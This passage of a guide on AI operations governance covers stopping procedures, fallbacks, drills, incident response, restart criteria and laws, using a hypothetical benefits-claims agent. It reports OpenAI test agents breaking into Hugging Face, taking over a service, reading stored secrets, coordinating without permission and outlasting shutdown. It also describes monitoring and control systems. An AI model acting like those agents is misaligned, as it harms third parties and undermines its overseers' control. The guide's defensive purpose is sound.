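2. **Revoke write access.** The agent's account loses its permission to change claims. Staff also close its open sessions, because a program that has already logged in may otherwise keep its old permissions for a while.
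3. **Stop new tasks.** Staff close the intake so that no further claims reach the agent. Otherwise it would go on opening claims, fail to save its work and perhaps try to find a way around the obstacle.
4. **Save the logs.** Staff copy the logs, the agent's instructions, the model's version number and the list of open claims to storage that the agent can't reach. Only then do they shut down the program's server, since a sudden shutdown can damage the logs.
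5. **Move the claims to staff.** Caseworkers take the half-finished claims first and then the waiting ones. The head of claims pauses the deadlines and tells the housing team that no suggestions will arrive.
6. **Confirm that everything has halted.** Staff look in the mail server, the claims database and the provider's usage records for any activity after the stop. They also submit an invented claim and check that nothing happens to it.

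To stop the agent more gradually, staff swap the second and third steps, so that it receives no new claims but can finish the open ones. A caseworker who only holds the letters carries out the first step and leaves the rest to the head of claims or the auditor.

The first three steps should take less than a minute, because an agent that has lost some of its access but is still running may behave unpredictably. If somebody has written and tested a script for these steps, the person who orders the stop can run all three from one button on the control page, as simply as stopping an escalator.

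If the director shuts the agent down permanently, the office also has to dismantle the system. *Statement 41*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, requires agencies to disable components that serve only the AI system, wipe or repurpose its computers, and end its cloud services without leaving data behind. They must keep the system's compliance records. The benefits office should copy those records before anyone wipes a server, because a claimant may appeal a year later and the log may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

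### Who does the work in the meantime?

While the agent is off, the office needs a fallback, meaning a manual or simpler process that does the same work. Sorting a claim by hand takes about three minutes, so 2,000 claims a day take 100 hours, or two and a half hours of overtime for each of the 40 caseworkers. At 30 euros an hour, a stop costs 3,000 euros a day.

Caseworkers can keep this up for a few days. Suppose that from the second week they manage only one extra hour each and sort 800 claims a day. The backlog then grows by 1,200 claims a day, and after ten working days 12,000 are waiting. After the restart, the agent's limit of 2,400 letters a day leaves room for only 400 claims beyond each day's new ones, so it needs another 30 working days to catch up. The director could raise the limit, but the newly repaired agent would then be running faster than it did before it failed.

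A simpler process would help more. In a long stop, caseworkers could pick out the claims from people whose rent is due within two weeks and let the others wait. Caseworkers also have to remember how to sort claims. The 200 daily audits are good practice, and if the office shares them among all 40 caseworkers, each checks five claims a day.

An operator without a fallback will hesitate to stop a harmful system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days. Few people probably depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on. They warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could kill people. They want developers to agree on fallbacks with their customers in advance, such as a less capable model or human staff, and to help customers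 with safety-critical work first.

### Measures short of a full stop

Partial measures cause less disruption than a full shutdown. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a set of them for AI developers, called "deployment corrections". A developer could limit who uses a model, how much, for what purpose and with which features, and could shut the model down if those limits weren't enough. The proposal covers models that customers reach through the developer's own service. Once a model's files are public, the developer can no longer enforce most of these limits.

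An operator can adapt the same measures. If the benefits agent makes too many mistakes with claimants who apply in a second language, the office can send only their claims to caseworkers. These claimants file 5% of claims, or 100 a day. Sorting those by hand takes five hours, compared with 100 hours for all claims. If one of the three approved letters contains an error, staff can withdraw that letter. If the agent recommends rejecting too many valid claims, the office can turn off its recommendations and let it continue sorting.

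Limiting the volume is less useful here. If the agent handled only 400 claims a day, the 200 daily audits would cover half its decisions, but caseworkers would have to sort the other 1,600, which would take 80 hours. The agent's error rate would also stay the same. Volume limits are better suited to harm that depends on speed, such as the mass production of misinformation.

Rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one that worked, and keeps the whole service running. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o. Rollback fixes a fault only if the new version caused it. If the agent is making errors because the office introduced a new claim form, the old version will probably make them too. An operator that rents its model also has to make sure that the provider still offers the old version.

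Some regulators and developers already use partial measures. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature in 2023, the fix was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions. Perez notes that every car stayed on the road. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had not captured. The company paused all access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

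A partial measure works only if the operator can separate the dangerous cases from the rest. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June, so an order that covered only foreigners ended access to Fable 5 for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with two invented cases. In one, criminals misuse a model through automated agents, and the company limits how many requests customers can send per hour, with an exception for approved users such as emergency services. In the other, attackers find ways around the model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but the attackers could break into those accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

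Staff often don't know at first how far a fault extends. In that case, the benefits office should start with a broad measure, such as holding all letters, and release the unaffected ones as it learns more. Starting with a narrow measure and widening it would save some overtime, but it would harm claimants whenever staff underestimated how far the fault extended. A narrow start would also suit a manager who wants to be seen to act without creating a backlog.

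### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. The figure covers internal work such as training, evaluation and data processing, but not ChatGPT or the models that customers rent, which run on a separate, more centralised setup according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

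According to the report, monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job, and can raise an alert or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and blocks the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

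This stops only the model's output, so commands the model has already issued may still run. It also takes effect only after someone or something has decided to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, teams should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a warning is a false alarm. But an OpenAI training job halts automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

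If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Engineers call this failing closed. It suits research, where a broken control system does little more than delay some experiments. A hospital that relied on an AI system to sort emergency patients could accept this only if staff were ready to take over at any moment. The benefits office could probably accept it, since most claims can wait a day.

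The faster a system can do harm, the more it matters how quickly the operator can stop it. The benefits agent handles about four claims a minute, so it would finish two or three in 35 seconds and about 125 in half an hour. At an error rate of 2%, even the longer delay adds only two or three wrong decisions. The audits that detect the fault take five days, so the office would gain far more from faster detection than from a faster stop. An agent that sends ten commands a second to other computers would send 350 in 35 seconds. Its operator needs automatic stops and a limit on the agent's speed, because no person could react in time.

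### Measuring a stop in a drill

An operator can find out its own stop time only by stopping the system, although few organisations test this. The benefits office can begin on its test copy. Staff feed the agent an invented claim every ten seconds and set the copy to send each letter immediately. They then plant a fault, such as a letter that contains another invented claimant's details, without telling the people on duty when it will appear. A drill might produce these times:

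| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The faulty letter appears | 10:00:00 |
| A caseworker reports it | 10:19:00 |
| The deputy on duty orders the stop | 10:26:00 |
| The last letter leaves | 10:26:20 |
| The agent makes its last change to a claim | 10:26:50 |
| The agent sends its last request to the model | 10:27:10 |
| Staff confirm that everything has halted | 10:41:00 |
| A caseworker sorts the first claim by hand | 11:05:00 |

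Only the 70 seconds between the order and the last request are roughly comparable to OpenAI's 35 seconds. Halving them would still leave more than 26 minutes between the fault and the halt, because people took 26 minutes to notice the fault and decide what to do. The other weak point is that the manual work started slowly, possibly because nobody could find the instructions for sorting by hand.

Staff should take the times from the mail server, the claims database and the provider's records, not from the agent's own account. They should run the drill at least once on the live system, at a quiet hour and with the fallback ready, because the test copy may not have the same stored logins, scheduled letters or automatic restarts. The office can also ask its suppliers for their times. Perez reports that Microsoft's internal AI standard requires its developers to state how long it takes for a rollback,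 or for switching off a feature, to reach every place where the system runs.

Some drills should begin with an alarm that looks like a familiar minor problem. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a common, long-standing problem with condensate in the pipes. A toxic chemical was causing the pressure, and its release killed four workers. A caseworker who has seen many harmless mail errors could dismiss a real leak of records in the same way.

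A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. A stop that fails one time in three would still pass five drills in a row about one time in eight. The office can't hold hundreds of drills with its staff, but it can run the technical steps automatically on the test copy every night. If they work 365 times in a row, the rule of thumb from the audits puts their true failure rate below about 0.8%, as long as nobody changes the system in the meantime. The nightly test can't show whether the deputy on duty will answer the phone, so the office still needs the unannounced drills.

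## How do these decisions work during an incident?

Once the auditor stops the benefits agent on Friday afternoon, no more wrong letters go out, but the office still has to handle the incident (an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did). Staff don't know why errors have increased, which claimants have the wrong letters, or when the agent can safely run again, and another 2,000 claims will arrive on Monday. How well staff cope depends mostly on decisions the office made months earlier.

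### Six stages of a response

Incident response has six stages: preparation, detection, assessment, containment, recovery and review. The method comes from computer security. Guidance published in 2012 by NIST, the US standards agency, assumed that a separate team would handle occasional incidents within a day or two and draw lessons afterwards. Its replacement, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), explains that incidents are now frequent and that recovery often takes weeks or months. It therefore treats preparation as part of everyday management and recommends that staff share lessons as soon as they learn them.

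Each stage relies on some of the five decisions.

| Stage | Decisions it relies on | What happens if nobody made them |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | All five | Staff have to make them during the incident |
| Detection | What counts as failure | Sixteen errors look like a bad week |
| Assessment | Permitted use; data and tools | Staff can't narrow down whom the agent may have harmed |
| Containment | Who can stop the system | Letters go out while staff look for someone to ask |
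| Recovery | What counts as failure; who answers publicly | The manager with the backlog decides that the agent is fixed, and claimants learn of the fault from the news |
| Review | All five | Staff fix the latest fault and leave the next one possible |

The more an AI system can access, the more staff have to check after an incident. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) advises investigators to ask what a compromised system could reach as well as what it did. The benefits agent can read only the claim that is open, so one misdirected letter exposes one household. If it could read the whole database, staff would have to check whether it had exposed anyone else.

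The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the same stages to AI. The coalition, a project of the standards body OASIS, tells organisations to settle roles, authorities and decision thresholds during preparation. In its example division of work, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal department gives advice. An office that copies this should not wait for legal advice before taking the model offline, because 180 letters may go out before anyone can reach a lawyer late on a Friday.

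Nelson and colleagues likewise want the incident policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. They add that an organisation's leaders may keep the decision for critical services. Reserving it for the director would be a mistake in the case of the benefits agent, because the director is in a meeting.

### When nobody has broken in

Most security incidents involve an attacker, and responders mostly work to find and remove them. The benefits agent's case involves no attacker. The agent used its own account, stayed within its permissions and got more claims wrong than before, so new passwords won't help, and there may be no software flaw to repair.

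Existing guidance covers this poorly. Nelson and colleagues deal only with cybersecurity. The Coalition for Secure AI counts bias and falling accuracy as incidents, but all six of its sample playbooks (step-by-step instructions for responders) are about attacks. An office worried about a rising error rate therefore has to write its own playbook.

The fault may also just raise the error rate, which makes it hard to tell whom it harmed. Auditors found 16 errors in 1,000 claims, but they would have found about ten at the normal rate of 1%. A wrong letter doesn't show whether the new fault caused it, so staff have to look for a pattern across many claims, such as a form or language that appears more often among the errors than among the other claims.

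Mistakes are harder to reproduce in an AI model than in ordinary software because the model can give different answers to the same input. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend reconstructing events from logs instead of running the system again. If the agent misreads a certain claim in one run out of 20, for example, staff would have to run that claim about 60 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

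| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit results by date | When the errors increased | The office |
| The agent's instructions and settings, with every change | Whether the office caused the fault | The office |
| The full prompt and the raw output for each claim | What the model received and produced | Both, if the office keeps its own copy |
| The model's version number | Whether the provider changed the model | The provider |
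| Tool logs | Which records the agent changed and which letters it sent | The office |
| Records of the provider's filters, updates and outages | Whether something changed that the office couldn't see | The provider |

Each log entry should carry the claim's number, so that staff can follow a claim from the uploaded document to the letter. The log is a risk because the prompts contain names, incomes and family details. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest treating it as a sensitive archive, with restricted access, a limit on how long it is kept, and masking where possible. That limit shouldn't be too short, because they describe an attack that goes unnoticed for three weeks, and an office that deletes its logs after two weeks would have no record of how it began.

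### What the contract should secure

An office that first asks for the provider's records during an incident may find that the provider has deleted them, or that its lawyers want to discuss the request. Nelson and colleagues advise customers to write incident disclosure and information sharing into their contracts, along with any authority the supplier has to act for them. The emergency attachment with the provider's phone number and its duty to halt the model should therefore also promise:

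- notice before the provider changes the model, and a version number with every answer
- storage of the relevant logs for an agreed period, and a halt to deletion as soon as the office reports an incident
- copies of those logs within a day, which the office may show to its auditor, a court or the affected claimants
- a warning when other customers report a similar fault
- a list of what the provider may switch off on its own initiative, and whom it must tell

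The warning matters because the office can't see other customers' errors. If 50 other agencies each have slightly more errors than usual one week, only the provider can tell that they all have the same problem.

A small office may not get all of this, but it needs no one's permission to record everything it sends to the model and everything that comes back, including prompts, outputs and tool requests. It would still have to rely on the provider to learn whether the model had changed.

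### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because of a fault in automated software. The software was not AI, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later published an unusually detailed account of the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying most of its findings.

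Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. From July 27, technicians installed new code on its eight servers in stages. One technician missed the eighth server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Nobody had tested Power Peg since that change. The new code also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

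The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Knight's senior staff soon saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, the monitoring screen did not display it, and nobody was required to act when it was crossed.

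Technology staff then looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it worked. The new code was not at fault, though it was natural to suspect it because the trouble started on the day of its release. After the rollback, those seven servers also ran Power Peg, and more customers' orders triggered it.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost an average of roughly ten million dollars a minute. Its trades also moved the market, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

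Disconnecting SMARS at 9:35 would have been disruptive, since about 1% of all US trading in listed shares went through it. But nobody had compared that disruption with the harm from waiting, and the SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. With it, they could have disconnected SMARS first and looked for the cause afterwards. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

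### Tracing the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. For days, neither company knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI, whereas at Knight everyone knew whose system was at fault.

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the tests; on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop them |
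| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes it offline |
| July 7 | The tests resume |
| July 11–13 | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts it out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face informs the public, having also reported the case to law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
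| July 19 | A new alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC; responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly names its models as the source |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI model that sorts security alerts helped flag the break-in. Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They first gave the more than 17,000 recorded actions to commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. An operator that plans to investigate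 with AI should test a model it can run itself before an incident.

However, Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the tests at OpenAI went on until July 19. OpenAI found the connection nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The evidence was split between the two companies. OpenAI had the agents' files, and Hugging Face had the traces of the intrusion, which included the name of an OpenAI server. When the companies compared credentials on July 20, they found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those OpenAI had discovered.

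OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and told the public the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent. The companies then cooperated, and OpenAI contributed to the 23-page review that Hugging Face published later that month, according to Fortune (2026).

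Deciding to stop was the slowest part of the response. On July 19, the first halt came five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, according to OpenAI's technical report. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August would have required responders to pause the activity by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. Responders would first have had to work out which activity to pause, because the alert did not identify the tests.

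The June alert is a clearer missed chance, because responders traced it to the tests and let them continue. Another OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in May, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what this meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Stopping everything took even longer. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but six days later they found one more version in use.

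### When may the system run again?

The tests resumed on July 7, after OpenAI had rebuilt the damaged service and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Within about a day, agents were on the open internet again through a weakness it did not know about. OpenAI had not determined why the agents kept trying or what they had told each other.

An operator can guard against this with restart criteria, the conditions that must hold before a stopped system runs again. Few rules supply them. Perez found that none of forty AI laws, standards and policies gives a complete account of what to preserve after a stop or when operation may resume. The benefits office could require five things:

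1. Staff understand the cause well enough to predict which claims go wrong.
2. The repaired agent has passed a test on claims that nobody used in repairing it.
3. Staff have identified the people whom the fault harmed and have begun to put things right.
4. Somebody other than the person who wants the agent back has signed.
5. The agent returns in stages.

Suppose staff discover that the provider replaced the model on Monday without notice, and that the new version misreads a tenancy form submitted with 1,500 of the week's 10,000 claims. If this explains the extra errors, they should be among those 1,500 claims. Staff can check whether they are, and they know where to look for the people harmed. Rechecking the 1,500 claims takes 75 hours, compared with 500 for all 10,000. The other 8,500 still contain about 85 ordinary errors, which the office accepts every week.

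The test for restarting the agent has to be stricter than the trigger for stopping it, because the office now needs evidence that the fault has gone. If the agent could restart after making fewer than 16 errors in 1,000 claims, an agent that still gets 2% wrong would pass about 15% of the time. With a limit of 12 errors, the faulty agent would pass only about 4% of the time, while a properly repaired agent would pass about 80% of the time.

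Staff shouldn't simply repeat the test after a failure, because with three attempts the faulty agent's chance of passing rises to about 11%. They have plenty of fresh material, since caseworkers are sorting 2,000 claims a day by hand. Where the agent and the caseworker disagree, a second caseworker can decide which was right. The test should also include enough of the tenancy forms to show whether the agent now reads them correctly.

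The separate signature is the condition most likely to meet resistance. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for leadership approval at key points of the recovery, but not independent approval. A director who has to explain the backlog to legislators may want the agent restored even more than the head of claims does. The benefits office already requires the auditor's agreement. OpenAI is now clarifying who may approve a restoration after its models misbehave.

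Bringing the agent back in stages limits the harm if restarting it turns out to be a mistake. For the first three days, the agent could sort all claims while staff hold its letters overnight and audit 400 claims a day instead of 200. Holding the letters costs 1,000 euros a day and the extra audits cost about 300, much less than the 3,000 euros a day for keeping the agent off. After that, the letters could go out immediately, and the extra audits could continue for two more weeks. The US government also let Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return in stages, though it based the stages on which customers got access.

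Sometimes nobody can find the cause of the errors, because engineers often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer. An office that insists on a full explanation might never restart its agent, so the first condition requires only a prediction. If staff can't make one, they can return to the previous model version, provided it passes the same test, or restart the agent with fewer tasks. For instance, it could sort claims while caseworkers choose the letters. The worst choice would be to restart the same agent because the errors seem to have stopped, since they may have stopped by chance.

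### What the review changes

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding a review within one or two weeks after an incident ends, and looking for weaknesses in the system rather than for someone to blame. People who fear punishment leave things out of their accounts. The review can still record who had the authority to act and whether they used it.

The more common mistake is to investigate too narrowly. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight Capital lost nearly 7.5 million dollars when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight limited the desk's system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders with nothing to stop them. The SEC found that Knight's responses to earlier incidents had only prevented "the exact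 problem at hand from recurring".

At the benefits office, a narrow fix would correct how the agent reads the tenancy form. A broader review would examine how a new model could handle 10,000 claims before anyone knew it was in use.

| Decision | Before the incident | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All new housing claims | Claims with the tenancy form go to caseworkers until the agent handles 300 of them without an error |
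| Data and tools | Letters leave as soon as the agent orders them | After any change of model, the mail system holds letters until the new version passes its test |
| Failure | 16 errors in 1,000 audited claims | The same, and any change of version that the provider did not announce |

The rule of thumb from the audits puts the true error rate on that form below about 1% after 300 forms without an error. The new rule for letters helps the most because it would also catch a new version that fails in a different way.

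OpenAI changed the same things on a larger scale. It removed the software service from its research environment, cut off outside connections and now restores them separately for each kind of work. It is writing triggers for behaviour that it had not previously treated as an emergency, such as agents coordinating without permission. It is also building a system that ends a test if the staff on call don't answer an alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made that estimate when it already understood the incident, so the monitoring may do less well with the next one.

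Each new trigger produces false alarms, so reviewers should be able to remove triggers as well as add them. Reviews also improve the office's rule for stopping early, which relies on a guess that faults occur in 2% of four-day periods. After two years the office will have records of about 120 such periods, and can replace the guess with the fault rate it has observed.

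## What do laws and governance frameworks require of operators?

So far the benefits office has written its own rules. The number of these rules that the law would have required depends on the country and, in the EU, on the year.

The table shows how the main instruments apply to organisations that run AI systems. "Binding" means the operator must settle at least part of the decision, "advisory" means the instrument only recommends doing so, and "silent" means the instrument doesn't address it. "Developers only" marks rules that don't apply to an operator who rents a model. The last column covers what the operator must tell affected people or the authorities.

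| Instrument | Permitted use | Data and tools | Failure | Stopping | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Binding | Binding for data | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| US Executive Order 14,409 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| White House memorandum M-25-21 (US federal agencies) | Binding | Binding for data | Binding | Binding | Binding |
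| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Silent | Silent | Developers only | Silent | Developers only |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Binding |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Silent | Silent | Developers only | Developers only | Silent |
| Korea, emergency shutdown | Silent | Silent | Binding | Binding | Silent |
| Vietnam, incident rules | Silent | Silent | Binding | Binding | Binding |
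| US market access rule (stockbrokers) | Silent | Binding | Binding | Binding | Silent |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Silent |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory |

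A rule can count as binding here and still leave gaps. None of the AI laws in the table sets an error rate at which an operator must stop the system, and a rule can require a stop without specifying who may order it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, works like a product safety law. It places the heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, those with sensitive uses such as hiring, education and public benefits. The benefits agent would probably count as high-risk because it recommends rejecting claims, and the Act's list includes systems used to assess whether people qualify for public assistance. An agent that only asked claimants for missing documents might not count, since the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks.

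Under Article 14, the provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider must also describe these oversight measures in the instructions for use.

Article 26 requires the operator to follow the provider's instructions, make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The operator must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An office that made its auditor the overseer but let only the director halt the agent would have trouble meeting the authority requirement.

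Article 26 also requires an operator to suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The operator must also inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "reason to consider", so the office's own limit of 16 errors in 1,000 claims would still be useful. An office that exceeded its written limit and kept using the system would find it hard to argue later that it had no reason for concern.

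Perez criticises this arrangement because the provider writes the instructions, and the operator has no independent way to find risks that remain when it follows them. The operator can also suspend only its own use. If 50 other agencies run the same faulty model, the benefits office can notify the authority but cannot stop those agencies' agents.

National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, within 15 working days at most, and can restrict or withdraw it themselves if the company does too little. They can demand measures even when a high-risk system complies with every rule. "Recall" includes disabling a system that customers already use, so an authority can end an operator's use of a system, but it has no power over the stop button. For general-purpose models, which many different systems share, the European Commission can require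 the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

An operator can also become a provider without meaning to, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or repurposing another system in a way that makes it high-risk. If the benefits office rents a general-purpose assistant and sets it up to judge claims, the office may become the provider of a high-risk system and have to build the stop mechanism itself. The original provider must cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that the Act requires this help for certifying the system, not for stopping it. The duty to act can therefore move to the party less able to carry it out.

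### What applies in the EU now

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26. That part will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the listed high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by August 2, 2030, even if the designs haven't changed. A benefits office that starts its agent today could run it for more than three years before the law required a stop button. A private company that doesn't significantly change its system might never need one. This gives operators a reason to avoid redesigning old systems, including some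 that a redesign would make safer.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able since August 2026 to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, the bans on certain practices, the transparency rules and the AI literacy duty. An ordinary operator must therefore avoid the banned uses, disclose some AI-made content and help staff learn about AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that, since the July amendment, operators no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of knowledge, only to support its development. It also reports that several member states have yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain systems.

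The amendment did strengthen one part of enforcement. The Commission's AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can order a company to open such a system to inspection and to retain the data and documents the AI Office needs. If the company refuses to submit to an investigation, the AI Office can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office would have these powers over an AI laboratory that runs its own model, as both provider and operator, while the national authority would continue to supervise the benefits office.

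### When an incident has to be reported

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A week of wrong letters might not qualify. If the agent wrongly rejected claims from people who applied in a second language, the office would have a stronger reason to report the fault, because it could amount to discrimination.

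| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 if somebody has died; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
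| Vietnam's AI law | Developer, provider, operator and user | Promptly |

The EU deadlines are maximums, and the provider must report sooner if it has established the likely link between the system and the harm. An operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the operator can't reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures.

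Only providers of high-risk systems have to report under Article 73, and the EU's postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Providers therefore probably have nothing to report under this article until December 2027, even though the postponement doesn't name it. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives them a form they can practise with in the meantime.

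California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents". These include death or injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Misdirected benefits letters fall far below that threshold.

Reporting is not a substitute for stopping the system. If nobody halted the benefits agent, it would handle at least another 20,000 claims in 15 days. The report may also reach people who can do little with it. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and New York's go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, but Perez notes that neither law specifies what the recipient should do next or gives it authority to intervene.

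### The United States

Congress has passed no general law on stopping AI systems, so operators face a mixture of federal instructions and state laws.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14,409 | Federal officials; voluntary for developers | In force since June 2026 |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies as operators | Issued in April 2025 |
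| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Current version takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and operators | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Would bind large developers | Introduced in July 2026; not law |

Executive Order 14409 directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show the government certain frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends several layers of controls and audits but has no provision for halting a system. The June order against Anthropic relied on export controls,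 not on the executive order.

The White House is stricter with its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, from its Office of Management and Budget, applies its main safeguards to "high-impact" uses of AI, where the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put these safeguards in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency that can't meet them must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. A federal benefits office would therefore already have to settle most of the five decisions, at least in part, but the memorandum doesn't cover a state office doing the same work.

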